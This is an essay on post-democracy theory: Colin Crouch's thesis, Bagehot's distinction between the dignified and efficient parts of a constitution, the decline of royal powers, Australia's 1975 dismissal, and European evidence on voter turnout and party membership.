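# Post-democracy: how democratic institutions can outlast popular control, and what automation would change

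## What post-democracy theory claims

Post-democracy is a political science term for a condition in which elections, parliaments and courts keep working while small political and economic elites make the decisions that matter. For example, an opposition party might win a fair election and take office lawfully, yet leave in place the pension cut that dominated the campaign, because the last government agreed to it with the country's creditors and the new one needs their money.

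The British sociologist Colin Crouch made the term famous. He first used it in a 73-page Fabian Society pamphlet, *Coping with post-democracy* (2000), and then in a short book, *Post-Democracy*, published in Italian in 2003 and in English in 2004. The French philosopher Jacques Rancière had already used the word in the 1990s for a politics of consensus in which enlightened elites govern and the masses trust them, but Crouch's sense prevailed. *Exhausted democracy* (Jörke, 2025) treats Crouch's diagnosis as the starting point of the current debate about a crisis of democracy. Farrell (2013), a friend and former student of Crouch, writes in the essay *Post-Democracy* that the book was very influential in continental Europe but had few readers in the United States.

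### Crouch's definition and the parabola

Crouch has repeated his definition in nearly the same words over time. In Carrigan's 2016 interview with him, *Post-democracy, post Brexit*, he described post-democracy as a situation in which elections, changes of government, free debate and the rule of law all continue but have become "a charade", because small groups of financial and political elites now make the major decisions.

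He chose the prefix "post-" deliberately, telling Carrigan in an earlier interview that a post-industrial society still makes and uses the products of industry, but its energy and inventiveness have gone elsewhere. A post-democratic society likewise keeps and uses all its democratic institutions, but they turn into "a formal shell".

In *Postdemokratie revisited*, the German edition of a book he published in 2020, Crouch uses a parabola to explain post-democracy. Something new gains importance, peaks and declines, perhaps to about the level where it began. Industry's share of output followed that path in most western economies, peaking in the 1970s. Those economies did not become pre-industrial again, since they kept the cities, the railways and the habits of factory life. In Crouch's view, democracy left a similar legacy. A country on the falling side of the curve may have no more popular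 control than it had on the rising side, but it has parties, parliaments and expectations that it lacked before. Crouch finds some hope in that legacy, but he also thinks it explains why people fail to notice the decline, since everything they associate with democracy is still visible.

One weakness of the comparison is that industrial output can be measured and plotted, whereas Crouch drew democracy's curve without data. Schenner (2015), in *A Comparison of Two Different Post-democratic Theories*, broadly agrees with Crouch but criticizes *Post-Democracy* for containing no quantitative evidence.

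In Crouch's account, nobody planned the decline. Globalisation moved major economic decisions beyond the reach of national elections. People with little interest in politics had once known which party was theirs from their class or religion, but these identities lost much of their meaning. Politicians who could no longer count on those loyalties turned to advertising and market research, and drew closer to the firms whose investment they wanted. In *Britain is mired in democratic crisis* (2019), the *Guardian* columnist Chakrabortty quotes the pamphlet's description of the election campaigns that followed as "a tightly controlled spectacle".

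Crouch has always insisted that western countries were moving toward post-democracy but had not reached it. In 2016 he said there was "far too much lively politics for that", and a year later he told Bernet (2017), in *Gespräch mit dem Soziologen Colin Crouch über Trump und die Postdemokratie*, that he had meant the book as a warning. This caution is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove. A country can move toward post-democracy for decades, and any sign of democratic life then shows only that it is not there yet.

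Crouch's answer to one critic shows the same difficulty. The political theorist Stephen Welch argued in *Hyperdemocracy* (2013) that democracy suffers from excess, because citizens now challenge every claim to authority. Crouch replied that both diagnoses describe the same condition, because politicians who no longer disagree about the country's direction look for differences in each other's private morals, or in the best way to teach children to read. He may well be right, but if quiet and noisy politics are both symptoms of post-democracy, the theory needs some other way to tell whether a country is post-democratic.

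### Formal and effective control

In a parliamentary system, voters are supposed to control policy indirectly. They choose representatives, the representatives put ministers in office and keep them there, and the ministers direct officials. Political scientists call this a chain of delegation, in which each link acts for the one before and answers to it. Crouch (2019), in *Post-Democracy and Populism*, explains that this accountability matters because representation gives some people power over others, and their interests can always diverge. The governed therefore need ways to check their representatives and to change their own minds later.

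Suppose most voters in a country want lower water bills. Both large parties have heard that a price cut would frighten investors, so neither offers one, and changing the government doesn't change water prices. After some years, a new party pressures parliament into passing a law on affordable water, but the law lets the minister set the price, and the minister does nothing. Members of parliament could vote the minister out, but that would bring down their own government, and many of them would lose their seats. Eventually, after newspapers complain, the minister asks officials for a cut. They reply that a 25-year contract entitles the water company to compensation. They have no figures of their own, so they calculate the amount from the company's accounts, and it is alarmingly high. The minister gives up, and bills stay the same even though everyone has followed the procedures.

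Formal control is the legal right to decide, or to dismiss those who decide. Effective control is the ability to change what is decided. The voters, the members and the minister had formal control throughout. The water company had no formal control but a good deal of effective control.

Effective control depends on whether policy would have been different if the public had wanted something different, and nobody can observe that directly. Being outvoted is part of democracy, so someone who wanted higher water bills to pay for new pipes and lost the argument has not lost effective control in this sense. The public can also have effective control without visibly exercising it. A minister who fears the next election may cut water bills before anyone asks, which from outside looks like a minister acting alone.

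Crouch's nearest real case comes from the European debt crisis. In *Post-democracy after the crises*, Crouch (2020) writes that the Greek and Italian parliaments had to either vote for prime ministers whom their international lenders, the EU's executive and an informal group of big banks had picked, or receive no help. The parliaments voted for them. "That is how post-democracy works", he writes, but he immediately calls this account over-simple because the governments that fell also had doubtful democratic credentials. Refusing to lend is also different from giving an order, and both parliaments could have said no and accepted the consequences. The definition does not specify how severe the consequences must be before parliaments no longer have a real choice.

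### How hollowing differs from backsliding and from delegation

Hollowing here means the loss of effective popular control while formal procedures stay in place. It differs from a coup, which removes the procedures outright, and from democratic backsliding, in which a government, usually an elected one, weakens them, for instance by packing the courts or rewriting the election rules in its own favor. Crouch is strict about this distinction. During the coronavirus pandemic, governments restricted movement and got parliaments to give up some of their scrutiny. Many observers saw democracy in decline, but Crouch thought "post-democracy" was an awkward label for it because he had coined the term for something subtler than taking power from parliaments directly.

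The two processes can occur together or separately. Greskovits (2015), in *The Hollowing and Backsliding of Democracy in East Central Europe*, compared Latvia and Hungary, which he considers extreme cases of backsliding. Hollowing came first in Latvia but not in Hungary, where citizens' lively participation before the crisis did not protect their institutions. However, Greskovits uses "hollowing" to mean declining popular involvement, which is narrower than loss of control and not a sure sign of it. People may abstain because voting changes nothing, or because they are fairly content.

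The United States, as the sociologist Craig Calhoun describes it, looks more like the Latvian sequence. His 2022 book described a long degeneration of American democracy. In Ræson's *We need to take seriously how broken liberal democracies were before Trump* (2025), he said that later events fitted the analysis, but that he and his co-authors had not expected such speed or such willingness to disregard the rule of law. Because cases run in both directions, there seems to be no fixed order in which a democracy loses its substance and its forms.

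Hollowing is harder to distinguish from ordinary delegation than from a coup. Every large state delegates. A parliament that lets a medicines agency license vaccines gives up nothing important as long as it can take the power back by a normal vote and voters can elect a parliament that would. The case is less clear when taking the power back would need the consent of other countries, or when every party with a chance of governing has ruled it out, though the parties may agree because their voters do. Crouch lists independent central banks and statistical agencies among the safeguards that protect the governed from their governors, so in his view decisions by an unelected body cannot be enough to show post-democracy.

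### Minimal and demanding definitions of democracy

Whether hollowing makes a country less democratic depends on what "democracy" means. The best-known minimal definition comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described democracy in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) as a method of choosing rulers in which politicians compete for the people's votes and the winners decide. Post-democracy by definition keeps that competition, so on Schumpeter's terms a post-democratic country is simply a democracy and Crouch's thesis is empty. Schumpeter would not have minded the voters' passivity either. Schenner explains that theorists of Schumpeter's school expected mass participation to produce bad laws and rather welcomed apathy.

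Minimal definitions of democracy are still in use. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), Adam Przeworski, the political scientist best known for defending one, attributes democracy's trouble to a crisis of representation that is giving rise to new parties. Some of those parties worry him, but their arrival is also what one would expect where competition for votes still works. Hugo Drochon's *Elites and Democracy* (2026) takes a related but more dynamic view. According to the publisher's summary in Progressive Geographies' *Hugo Drochon, Elites and Democracy* (2025), democracies are always ruled by elites, and the thing to watch is the struggle between rising elites and ruling ones. On that view, a country would be worrying if no new group could enter the ruling elite.

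In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked for much more: equal votes for all adults, real chances to take part and to understand the issues, and final control of the agenda, meaning that citizens can decide which matters come up for decision. He had been less demanding in the 1950s, when he described politics mainly as bargaining among interest groups, with farmers, businessmen and consumers each backing the candidate who offered them something. McManus (2026) recalls in *Can Elite Rule Be Reconciled with Democracy?* that Dahl also came to believe that capitalism concentrates economic power in ways that produce outsized political influence.

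Dahl's standard makes the thesis specific enough to test. The water example fails the standard at the first link, where no party would raise the question. If hollowing is real, such matters should be more common than they used to be, and government policy should follow changes in public opinion less closely than it once did, even though the election rules are the same.

Crouch's standard for democracy is about as demanding as Dahl's. He writes that democracy flourishes when most ordinary citizens have ample opportunity to shape the public agenda, through discussion and their own organisations, and actually use that opportunity. He admits that no country will ever fully meet this standard, but defends it because people who lower the ideal to match existing practice become complacent. This is a fair point, although since every country has always fallen short of the ideal, today's shortfall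 does not prove that democracy has declined. Proving that requires a comparison with an earlier and better period, which Crouch offers. He places what he calls the democratic moment in the 1930s for the United States and Scandinavia and just after the Second World War for most of western Europe, when millions of people joined parties and unions and the powerful had not yet learned to manage them. Critics doubt that the period was as good as he suggests.

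### Other authors, and what Crouch changed

Several other writers, from different starting points, also concluded that voters have lost control, though they disagree a good deal about who has it now. The Irish political scientist Peter Mair argued in *Ruling the Void* (2013) that citizens and politicians had withdrawn from each other, leaving parties that govern but barely represent. He and his American colleague Richard Katz had earlier described the cartel party, which depends on state resources and tacitly cooperates with its rivals to keep receiving them. Sheldon Wolin, an American political theorist, used the term inverted totalitarianism for the combination of corporate power and a demobilised public. The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck holds that indebted states answer to their creditors as well as to their citizens.

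In 2020 Crouch kept his thesis but admitted three important mistakes. He had concentrated on democratic moments and neglected the institutions that protect democracy the rest of the time. He had underestimated xenophobic populism, which he now considered more an intensification of post-democracy than an answer to it. And he had failed to see that parts of feminism were the distinctive politics he had been looking for among the new middle and lower classes. He also called his early welcome for the internet naive, because very rich people had learned to use it to make one source look like many separate voices.

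The first of these corrections is the most fundamental. Crouch concluded that courts and parliaments had served a real purpose all along, after movements appeared that did not accept the independence of judges or the role of parliaments. In the early 2000s, he explains, one could take the constitutional order for granted, and even see it as something that "disguises post-democracy as democracy". Little would be lost by breaking these institutions if they were only a shell, but since they serve a real purpose, even a hollowed democracy still has a lot to lose. The pamphlet had advised citizens on how to cope, while the new book calls for confrontation.

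To show how far things had moved, he cites the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, in which the share of the world's population living in full democracies fell from 13 per cent in 2006 to 4.5 per cent in 2017. The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because about half of it came from the index downgrading the United States to a "flawed democracy" in its 2016 edition.

Crouch's most recent book, *Exclusion and the New Politics of Hatred* (2026), follows up the loss of political identity he named as a cause in 2003. In *The Heart of the Labour Party has to be won*, he tells Pearson that he now regards conflicts over who belongs to a society as more basic than class. His article on the book, *The End of Policies of Social Inclusion?*, traces the change to the 1980s, when service jobs with no political history began to replace work in industry and mining. For a long time this seemed to matter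 little, he writes, because most people still expected to become slightly better off every year. The financial crisis and the pandemic ended that expectation, and parties that promised to exclude someone grew after each. The article does not use the word post-democracy and barely mentions globalisation, the other cause he named in 2003.

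## How an institution keeps its form after losing its power

The idea that an institution can keep its form while power moves elsewhere is much older than Crouch's theory. Its classic statement is about the British monarchy and comes from the journalist Walter Bagehot's *The English Constitution* (1867). Bagehot complained that the standard accounts of British government were out of date. People said that the monarch, Lords and Commons shared power and checked one another, or that one group made the laws and another carried them out. Bagehot thought they were repeating phrases that had been true in their fathers' time.

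### Dignified and efficient parts

Bagehot divided old constitutions into dignified and efficient parts. The dignified parts, headed in Britain by the Queen, "excite and preserve the reverence of the population". The efficient parts do the governing. The most important of these was the Cabinet, a committee that Parliament in effect chose, mostly from its own members, and that could have Parliament dissolved.

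He thought the dignified parts were useful because a government has to gain authority before it can use any. They "raise the army, though they do not win the battle", he wrote. He thought people obey from habit and because age and pomp impress them, and that hardly anyone obeys a committee out of admiration for its work. The Queen won people's loyalty, which the Cabinet then used.

The monarchy also hid the Cabinet from view, and Bagehot called it a disguise that let the real rulers change without most people noticing. He remarked in a footnote that a London cabman told to drive to Downing Street, the seat of government, would most likely never have heard of it, and he called the country a "disguised republic". He approved of the disguise because he thought most English people were unfit to choose a government and liable to take fright if they learned how close they were to doing so. He offered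 little evidence that they were unfit beyond inviting doubters to go into their kitchens and try an intellectual conversation with the housemaid.

The mechanism requires only that people judge who governs by what they can see, so it doesn't depend on Bagehot's snobbery. It can work in either direction. Bagehot described a disguised transfer of power from a hereditary ruler to elected politicians, while Crouch describes a disguised transfer away from voters.

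### How the Crown lost its powers

In the 1770s George III still largely ran the government. Walter Bagehot writes that Lord North, the king's chief minister, hated the war in America but carried it on because the king approved of it. Less than a century after the war, Bagehot could say that Queen Victoria would have to sign her own death warrant if both houses of Parliament sent it to her.

The monarch lost the veto first, although no law abolished it. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and guide to the Proceedings*, the last refusal came in 1708, when Queen Anne blocked a bill on the Scottish militia. The Globalist explains that Parliament had changed its mind and wanted the bill stopped, so the last veto that defied Parliament must be older. Each reign without a refusal made a later refusal harder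 to justify. In 1910 the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, called the veto "literally as dead as Queen Anne", a remark that Blackburn (2023) quotes with approval in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State*.

The monarch took longer to lose the power to choose a government. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's ministry, but its replacement could not control the House of Commons, and after five months the king had to take Melbourne back. No British monarch has dismissed a prime minister since. The government's Cabinet Manual, quoted in *Lascelles Principles*, records the view that the episode undermined the sovereign.

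Most of the remaining powers passed to ministers. The monarch still signs orders and makes appointments, but on ministers' "advice", which is binding despite its name, as Torrance (2023) explains in *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*. The minister who gave the advice answers for it in Parliament. Ministers exercise other powers directly, including some over treaties. Torrance also notes that many of the Crown's old powers were abolished or replaced by statutes. The veto and the choice of prime minister, however, fell out of the monarch's use without being abolished.

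These powers still exist in law, but a monarch could hardly use them without causing a crisis. Blackburn thinks a monarch who used them against either major party would risk forced abdication or the end of the monarchy. Few bills could be bad enough for a monarch to think that risk justified.

### Why the form survives

Bagehot's main explanation was loyalty. Rulers who keep an old form inherit the obedience that goes with it, which they would have to earn again if they changed the form. He pointed to the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II. In law, little changed at first except the dynasty, but the dynasty was all that most people saw, and until George III's accession in 1760 the government had to worry about a rival claimant to the throne. The later shift of power from king to Cabinet was arguably a bigger change but caused much less alarm.

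Politicians also rarely want to spend time and effort abolishing a power that nobody uses. Blackburn reports that almost all the proposals to write down the monarch's powers got no further than manifestos, consultation papers and backbenchers' bills. The exception was a 2011 act that took away the power to dissolve Parliament early. Parliament repealed it in 2022 and restored the power.

The people who really hold a power may have their own reasons to keep the form. For example, ministers can often act in the Crown's name without a vote in Parliament. In 1999 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell proposed a bill to require Parliament's approval for military action against Iraq. Bills that affect the Crown's powers need the monarch's consent, and the Queen refused it. Dalyell would not blame her, according to *More to the royal prerogative than meets the eye*. Ministers had advised the refusal, and the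 power at stake was effectively theirs. Long before, the legal historian F. W. Maitland, whom Torrance quotes, had warned his students that the Crown was "a convenient cover for ignorance" and told them to keep asking who legally held each power.

That ministers benefit doesn't mean that they planned it. Bagehot himself wrote that the English had "stumbled on" their constitution.

### Dormant or dead: Australia in 1975

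People often find out whether an unused power still exists by trying to use it. A few years before Bagehot wrote, Queen Victoria tried to appoint members of the House of Lords for life. The Lords refused to accept this, saying that the Crown had lost the power through long disuse. Bagehot thought that about a hundred royal powers were similarly doubtful.

In Australia, the governor-general represents the monarch and normally acts on the prime minister's advice. The powers to act without that advice are called reserve powers, and Australia tested one of them in 1975. The Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam, had a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate. In October, the opposition used its Senate votes to hold up the bills that funded the government and said it would continue until Whitlam agreed to an election, which he refused to do.

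Madden and Laing's *The dismissal* describes what happened next. On 10 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, obtained the chief justice's written opinion that he had the right to dismiss the government. He dismissed it the next day and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister. The Senate passed the funding bills that afternoon, according to the National Archives of Australia's *The Dismissal, 1975*. Kerr then dissolved both houses on the advice of Fraser, who had no majority in the lower house. Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

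Whitlam himself had nominated Kerr the year before. The National Archives of Australia notes that some constitutional lawyers doubt whether a governor-general may dismiss a government that has a majority in the lower house, but Kerr did so anyway. The Round Table concludes from his correspondence with Buckingham Palace, made public in 2020, that he made the decision alone, without orders from London. The Queen's private secretary had told him that the reserve powers should be used only as a last resort. A campaigner for the letters' release told Euronews (2020) that Kerr should have discussed those powers with his prime minister rather than with the Palace.

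Kerr succeeded partly because of things he did not control. Fraser could get the money bills through the Senate at once, and the voters could have punished him within weeks but didn't. Kerr also had a precedent from 1932, when the governor of New South Wales dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang. Lang's government then also suffered a massive defeat, according to the Mandurah Mail. William IV's chosen ministers had an election too, but failed to win a majority. Whether an unused power can still be used seems to depend less on the legal texts than on whether other people would go along with it.

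For that reason the British position remains uncertain. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's office claimed that the Queen could not remove him even if he lost a confidence vote and refused to resign. Eaton (2019) argued in *Why the Queen could sack Boris Johnson as prime minister* that she could, provided another leader had MPs' support. The UK Government's *Dissolution Principles* lists dismissing the prime minister among the powers only the sovereign can exercise. Blackburn accepts that the monarch would have to dismiss a prime minister who lost a confidence vote and then neither resigned nor called an election, because no court could do it. But he insists that this would be a duty involving no personal choice. He also thinks Australia is a poor guide, since governors-general are chosen on merit and serve limited terms.

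### A test for ceremonial power

The cases above suggest two conditions for a single office-holder to have effective control. The outcome would have been different if the office-holder had wanted something else, and the office-holder could have made that outcome last. Royal assent fails the first condition because a modern monarch who dislikes a bill signs it anyway. William IV met the first condition by changing the government, but failed the second because he could not make the change last. Kerr's intervention met both.

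The monarch's duty to dismiss a prime minister, as Blackburn describes it, is a less obvious case. Nobody else could legally remove the prime minister, yet the monarch's wishes would make no difference. An office can therefore be indispensable while the person in it controls nothing. The same may be true wherever a procedure requires a signature, including a human sign-off on a machine's decision.

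Bagehot proposed a similar exercise: imagining the government without the Queen and seeing what changed. He concluded that when one party had a majority and an agreed leader, the best sovereign could do no good and the worst no harm. But the sovereign might have a real choice when the largest party was split or three parties competed. Because the same office can affect the outcome in some situations and not in others, it makes sense to ask about particular decisions.

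The test also requires disagreement. A president who signs every bill for thirty years may be powerless, or may agree with them all. The best evidence comes from conflicts, which are rare.

Some defenders of ceremonial offices would reply that the test measures the wrong thing. Bagehot gave the monarch the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. He wrote that a shrewd king with decades of experience might not change a minister's course, but "he would always trouble his mind". The legal commentator David Allen Green (2022), in *Yes, part of our [expletive] constitution is (or was) a letter written*, values the Crown less for the powers it has than for the powers it prevents others from having. A prime minister who must ask for an election, and who cannot be quite sure of the answer, may decide not to ask. Blackburn fears the opposite, that politicians who believe the monarch might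 step in will break off their own negotiations and appeal to the palace. This is hard to settle from the record because a request that nobody made leaves little trace.

Restraint is easier to see in Iceland. Its president, whose role is largely ceremonial, twice refused to sign bills to compensate Britain and the Netherlands for the collapse of the online bank Icesave, and voters rejected the terms in two referendums. Andeweg (2019), in *Peter Mair on representative democracy*, still counts this as a win for outside pressure, since Iceland reluctantly met its obligations. That seems too pessimistic, because the refusals probably changed who paid. The money eventually came from the failed bank's own assets, and a European court ruled that the Icelandic state had not broken the rules on deposit guarantees.

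### Elections as ceremony

Katz and Mair (1995), in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*, applied Bagehot's word "dignified" to elections. In their account of parties that rely on the state, no major party is ever completely out of power, and the parties' programmes grow more alike. Elections then become a "dignified" part of the constitution and provide "a peaceful ritual" for renewing the leadership. Voters are in effect in the Queen's position, since they make the government legitimate but their choice has little effect on what it does.

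The comparison is imperfect, because voters use their power regularly and governments that lose elections do leave. The question is whether policy changes too. Katz and Mair themselves thought that elections still told rulers whether the public was satisfied. Andeweg goes further and argues that not all elections are merely dignified. He says that people increasingly decide whether to vote based on what is at stake, and that differences between parties still affect what governments do. If he is right, voters still change policy at least some of the time.

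The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman is gloomier. In *How Democracy Ends* (2018) he describes a "zombie democracy", in which the people watch a performance and "their role is to give or withhold applause". The Intercept's *Democracy Dies in the Blinding Light of Day* (2018) quotes his point that this passivity gives good cover to anyone who wants to subvert democracy, since citizens are used to watching others decide. He counts referendums as part of the performance. According to a review in the London Review of Books, he thinks political elites choose the questions and decide what the answers mean. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union only partly fits this account. The government chose the question, campaigned to stay and lost, but politicians then spent years arguing over what the answer meant.

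Runciman's book ends with an American presidential inauguration in 2053. Elections have continued on schedule, but the country's biggest problems remain untouched. In a published conversation with the philosopher Joshua Cohen, Runciman argued that this falls short even of Schumpeter's minimal definition of democracy, because Schumpeter expected a change of government to make a real difference to what got done.

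Cohen objected that political movements always come as a surprise. People in the early 1950s did not predict the civil rights movement, and in the 1980s campaigners against nuclear weapons arguably influenced policy on a highly technical subject. Runciman agreed that something similar could happen again, but thought it would be harder because the institutions are weaker and the problems less familiar. If Cohen is right, an electorate that behaves like an audience may still have power it isn't using, and its rulers might not find out until people used it.

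## Why citizens withdrew from parties and elections, and how far they have returned

Runciman describes citizens who watch politics as a performance, whereas Peter Mair worried more about people who had lost interest in it. Mair's 2006 article *Ruling the Void*, the basis for his later book, argued that indifference to politics mattered more than open hostility to politicians. He added that some politicians encouraged this indifference, such as Tony Blair, who said as prime minister, "I was never really in politics".

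### Mair's double withdrawal

The mutual withdrawal Mair described was from political parties, where citizens and politicians used to meet. Citizens were retreating into private life or groups with narrower concerns, and party leaders into parliament and government. In the book version of *Ruling the Void*, he describes the mass parties of the twentieth century as the centre of networks of unions, churches, farmers' groups and social clubs. These networks shrank, but the parties also loosened their ties to them because leaders wanted to win votes from everybody. Leaders often came to listen more to focus groups than to conference delegates, and to rely on the state for money. A party that lost an election now saw itself as waiting to govern again.

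His argument is hard to test because either retreat could explain the other. Most of his figures are about citizens, and he used four indicators: turnout, volatility, party loyalty and party membership.

*¿Gobernar el vacío?*, the Spanish version of Mair's article, puts average turnout in western Europe at around 84 per cent from the 1950s to the 1970s, 81.7 per cent in the 1980s and 77.6 per cent in the 1990s. Because a fall of that size didn't look alarming, Mair also looked at when the record lows occurred, as climate researchers do with record years. He took the three lowest turnouts since 1950 in each of 15 countries and found that 34 of the 45 had come in 1990 or later.

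Volatility measures how much parties' vote shares change from one election to the next, on a scale from 0 to 100. It averaged 12.6 in the 1990s, about four points more than in the previous two decades. Mair admitted that this still meant more stability than change.

For party loyalty he relied on election studies, which ask voters whether they feel attached to a party. Russell Dalton and Martin Wattenberg had collected the answers in *Parties without Partisans* (2000). Over roughly the last two decades of the twentieth century, the share of voters who identified with a party fell in 17 of the 19 countries with data, all but Belgium and Denmark. The share who identified strongly fell in all 19. In most countries, more people also waited until the campaign or the last days before the vote to decide.

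Mair was impressed that nearly all the indicators moved in the same direction in nearly all the countries, which rarely happens in comparative politics. Dalton concluded that the cause must be broader than the peculiarities of each country.

### Why turnout fell

Globalisation might be one broad cause. If national governments can no longer decide much, people might sensibly stop voting in national elections. This explanation would fit post-democracy theory well, and several earlier studies had supported it.

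Kostelka and Blais, in *The Generational and Institutional Sources of the Global Decline in Voter Turnout* (2021), tested competing explanations for the decline in turnout with data on 1,421 national elections between 1945 and 2017 and 314,071 survey responses. Average turnout fell from about 77 per cent of registered voters in the late 1960s to about 67 per cent after 2010. The spread of democracy to countries with low turnout did not cause this, because turnout fell as much in the 20 countries that had voted continuously since the 1940s. Turnout did not fall in established democracies that punish people for not voting.

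The study compared each country with itself over time to test how much of the change in turnout between decades each explanation could account for. It measured globalisation by foreign investment and by the distance between left and right parties, which globalisation might narrow. Neither had a detectable effect, and turnout was if anything slightly higher when foreign investment was higher. Union decline, lowering the voting age to 18 and income inequality had effects in the expected direction, but these were too weak to distinguish from chance. Falling party membership also had no effect distinguishable from chance. Elections with less decisive winners explained a little of the decline in turnout.

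Generational change explained much more. Most people form a habit of voting or not voting by their late twenties, so turnout changes mainly as new generations replace old ones. Kostelka and Blais argue that people who grow up in a rich society, whatever their own family's income, defer less to authority and feel less strongly that voting is a duty. They compared people born before and after the year when their country's income per head reached Britain's 1960 level, about $12,000 in 2011 prices. The United States reached that level in 1941. In the surveys, after adjusting for age, people born after the threshold year had a 62 per cent chance of voting, compared with 68 per cent for those born before it. The gap narrowed when they used a higher or lower income threshold, which suggests that their original choice was about right.

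More frequent elections also lowered turnout. French voters could go to the polls about three times in the three years before the parliamentary election of 1978, and nine times in the three years before that of 2017, which had the lowest turnout since the Second World War. Some people feel that voting once is enough, parties can't campaign at full strength all the time, and each new elected body makes the others a little less important. This part of the decline is hardly a withdrawal, because someone who votes in five of nine elections still votes more often than someone who votes in all three of three.

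In 18 democracies that held elections in both the 1960s and the 2010s, turnout fell by 8 percentage points. Generational change accounts for 2.9 to 4.5 points of the decline, more elected institutions and fewer elections held on the same day for 1.4 to 1.7, and party competition for 0.5 to 1. The researchers' summary for The Conversation gives only the upper estimates for the two main causes, 56 and 21 per cent of the decline. The lower estimates are about 36 and 18 per cent. If the lower estimates for all three causes are right, 40 per cent of the decline is unexplained.

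These results count against the idea that people stopped voting because globalisation had made elections pointless, but they do not rule it out. Foreign investment is a rough measure of the limits on a government's choices, and debts or treaties may constrain it more. The generational explanation is also partly compatible with Mair's argument. Kostelka and Blais cite earlier work by Blais and Daniel Rubenson, in which the generation gap disappeared once they allowed for sense of duty and external efficacy, the belief that politicians respond to people like oneself. Younger generations have less of both, and a weaker belief that politicians respond is what one would expect if voters had lost effective control.

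### Parties without members

Party membership fell much further than turnout. *Going, going, . . . gone?* (van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke, 2012) provides the standard count, using the parties' own figures for 27 European countries, mostly for 2007 to 2009. In the average country, party members made up 4.7 per cent of the electorate. The share ranged from 17.3 per cent in Austria to 0.7 per cent in Latvia. The table shows eight countries for which the paper also has figures from around 1980.

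| Country | Membership ratio, 2007–2009 (%) | Change since about 1980 (percentage points) | Change in number of members (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 17.3 | −11.2 | −29 |
| Greece | 6.6 | +3.4 | +149 |
| Italy | 5.6 | −4.1 | −36 |
| Norway | 5.0 | −10.3 | −63 |
| Spain | 4.4 | +3.2 | +375 |
| Germany | 2.3 | −2.2 | −27 |
| France | 1.9 | −3.2 | −53 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | −2.9 | −68 |

The ratio fell in all 13 long-established democracies, by nearly 5 percentage points on average, and the number of members almost halved. In 1980, Greece and Spain had only recently left dictatorship, and their parties had very few members. Parties may exaggerate their membership, so van Biezen and colleagues compared the parties' figures with a 2008 survey that asked people whether they belonged to a party, and the two sources agreed fairly well.

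Many parties did not seem to mind losing members. Van Biezen and colleagues found that most were more interested in professional campaigning than in their members. The remaining members were also unusual. In Germany, 35 per cent of them worked in the public sector, compared with 7 per cent of the workforce. The researchers wondered whether such members still belonged to civil society or had become the outer ring of the political class. If they had, a party could consult its members and still learn little about what the public wanted.

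More recent comparative figures are given by type of party rather than by country. Van Haute, in *Party membership in Europe*, reports that in 2017 and 2018 the average social democratic party enrolled 0.61 per cent of its country's electorate, the average conservative party 0.43 per cent and the average Green party 0.10 per cent. The large old parties kept losing members through the 2010s. The Greens grew, but from too low a base to offset those losses, and populist right parties have also been gaining members. In Central and Eastern Europe, typically 1 to 3 per cent of the population belong to a party, according to Hefele and Muzergues's *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe*, completed in December 2025.

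Some parties have recently grown fast. Germany's left-wing Die Linke passed 100,000 members in 2025 by its own count, about twice as many as two years before. In Britain, Reform UK announced in December 2024 that it had more members than the Conservatives, who had about 132,000 at their leadership election that autumn. Even so, each party's members are a tiny share of its country's electorate.

Van Haute also warns against treating 1945 as the normal starting point, because large membership parties were rare before the war. On that view, membership rose and fell much like the parabola Crouch drew for democracy as a whole. But high party membership does not prove popular control either. Hefele and Muzergues note that many people in the western Balkans join a party because membership helps them get jobs and services.

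### Indifferent voters or choosier ones

Andeweg accepts Mair's figures but not his interpretation of them. Mair thought that people who keep changing parties don't care much. Andeweg asks whether they might be choosing for themselves, based on programmes or results, now that class and church no longer decide their vote. Mair's own book gives this view some support, since it quotes a 1967 review of voting studies which said that most voters "chose" a party about as much as a Sunday worshipper chooses to be Anglican rather than Baptist. Switching parties looks like an improvement on that. Andeweg suspects that Mair was too fond of the old mass parties, whose members often took part because their leaders told them to.

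Volatility figures cannot settle the argument, because they don't distinguish bored voters who switch parties from careful ones. Even careful switching gives voters control over policy only if the parties offer different policies and carry them out.

Andeweg also objects that few people stay away from several elections in a row, which fits his view that voters look at what is at stake. This matters for popular control because a government takes a risk if it ignores people who may vote next time. But the studies he cites on repeated abstention date from 1984 and 1991, before most of the decline that worried Mair. A generation with a weaker sense of duty may well contain more people who never vote.

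### Higher turnout without lasting organisations

If Andeweg is right, turnout should recover when people think a lot depends on the result. It has in several countries. The American presidential election of 2020 had the highest turnout for 120 years, according to The Conversation. Official results show that turnout rose from 70.8 per cent in 2009 to 82.5 per cent in 2025 in German federal elections, from 51 per cent in 2015 to 74 per cent in 2023 in Polish parliamentary elections, and from 47.5 per cent in 2022 to 66.7 per cent in 2024 in the first round of French parliamentary elections. Elsewhere it kept falling, to 64 per cent in Italy in 2022, the lowest since the war, and to about 60 per cent in Britain in 2024, the lowest since 2001. The record is mixed, rather than the steady decline that Mair seemed to expect.

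The historian Anton Jäger argues in *Hyperpolitics* (2026) that people have returned to politics but not to political organisations. He described this to Steinmetz-Jenkins (2026), in *Do We Live in the Age of "Hyperpolitics"?*, as "repoliticization without reinstitutionalization". In the 1920s and 1930s, people cared intensely about politics and joined parties and unions in large numbers. By the 1990s they did neither. After the financial crisis of 2008, strong feeling about politics came back in protests, arguments and eventually higher turnout, but it rarely took a lasting form. Jäger thinks this hurts the left more than the right, which can rely on private donations and mostly wants to preserve existing arrangements.

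A review of the book in the London Review of Books gives a small example from 2016, when the London borough of Tower Hamlets consulted parents about its plan to close almost half of its centres for young children. One man called the meeting a scam, the mood lifted, and parents started a campaign. The council set a date to hear their case, moved it twice and then apparently forgot about it. The campaign sent its last email that December. A union or a well-run party branch would probably have kept asking for a new date.

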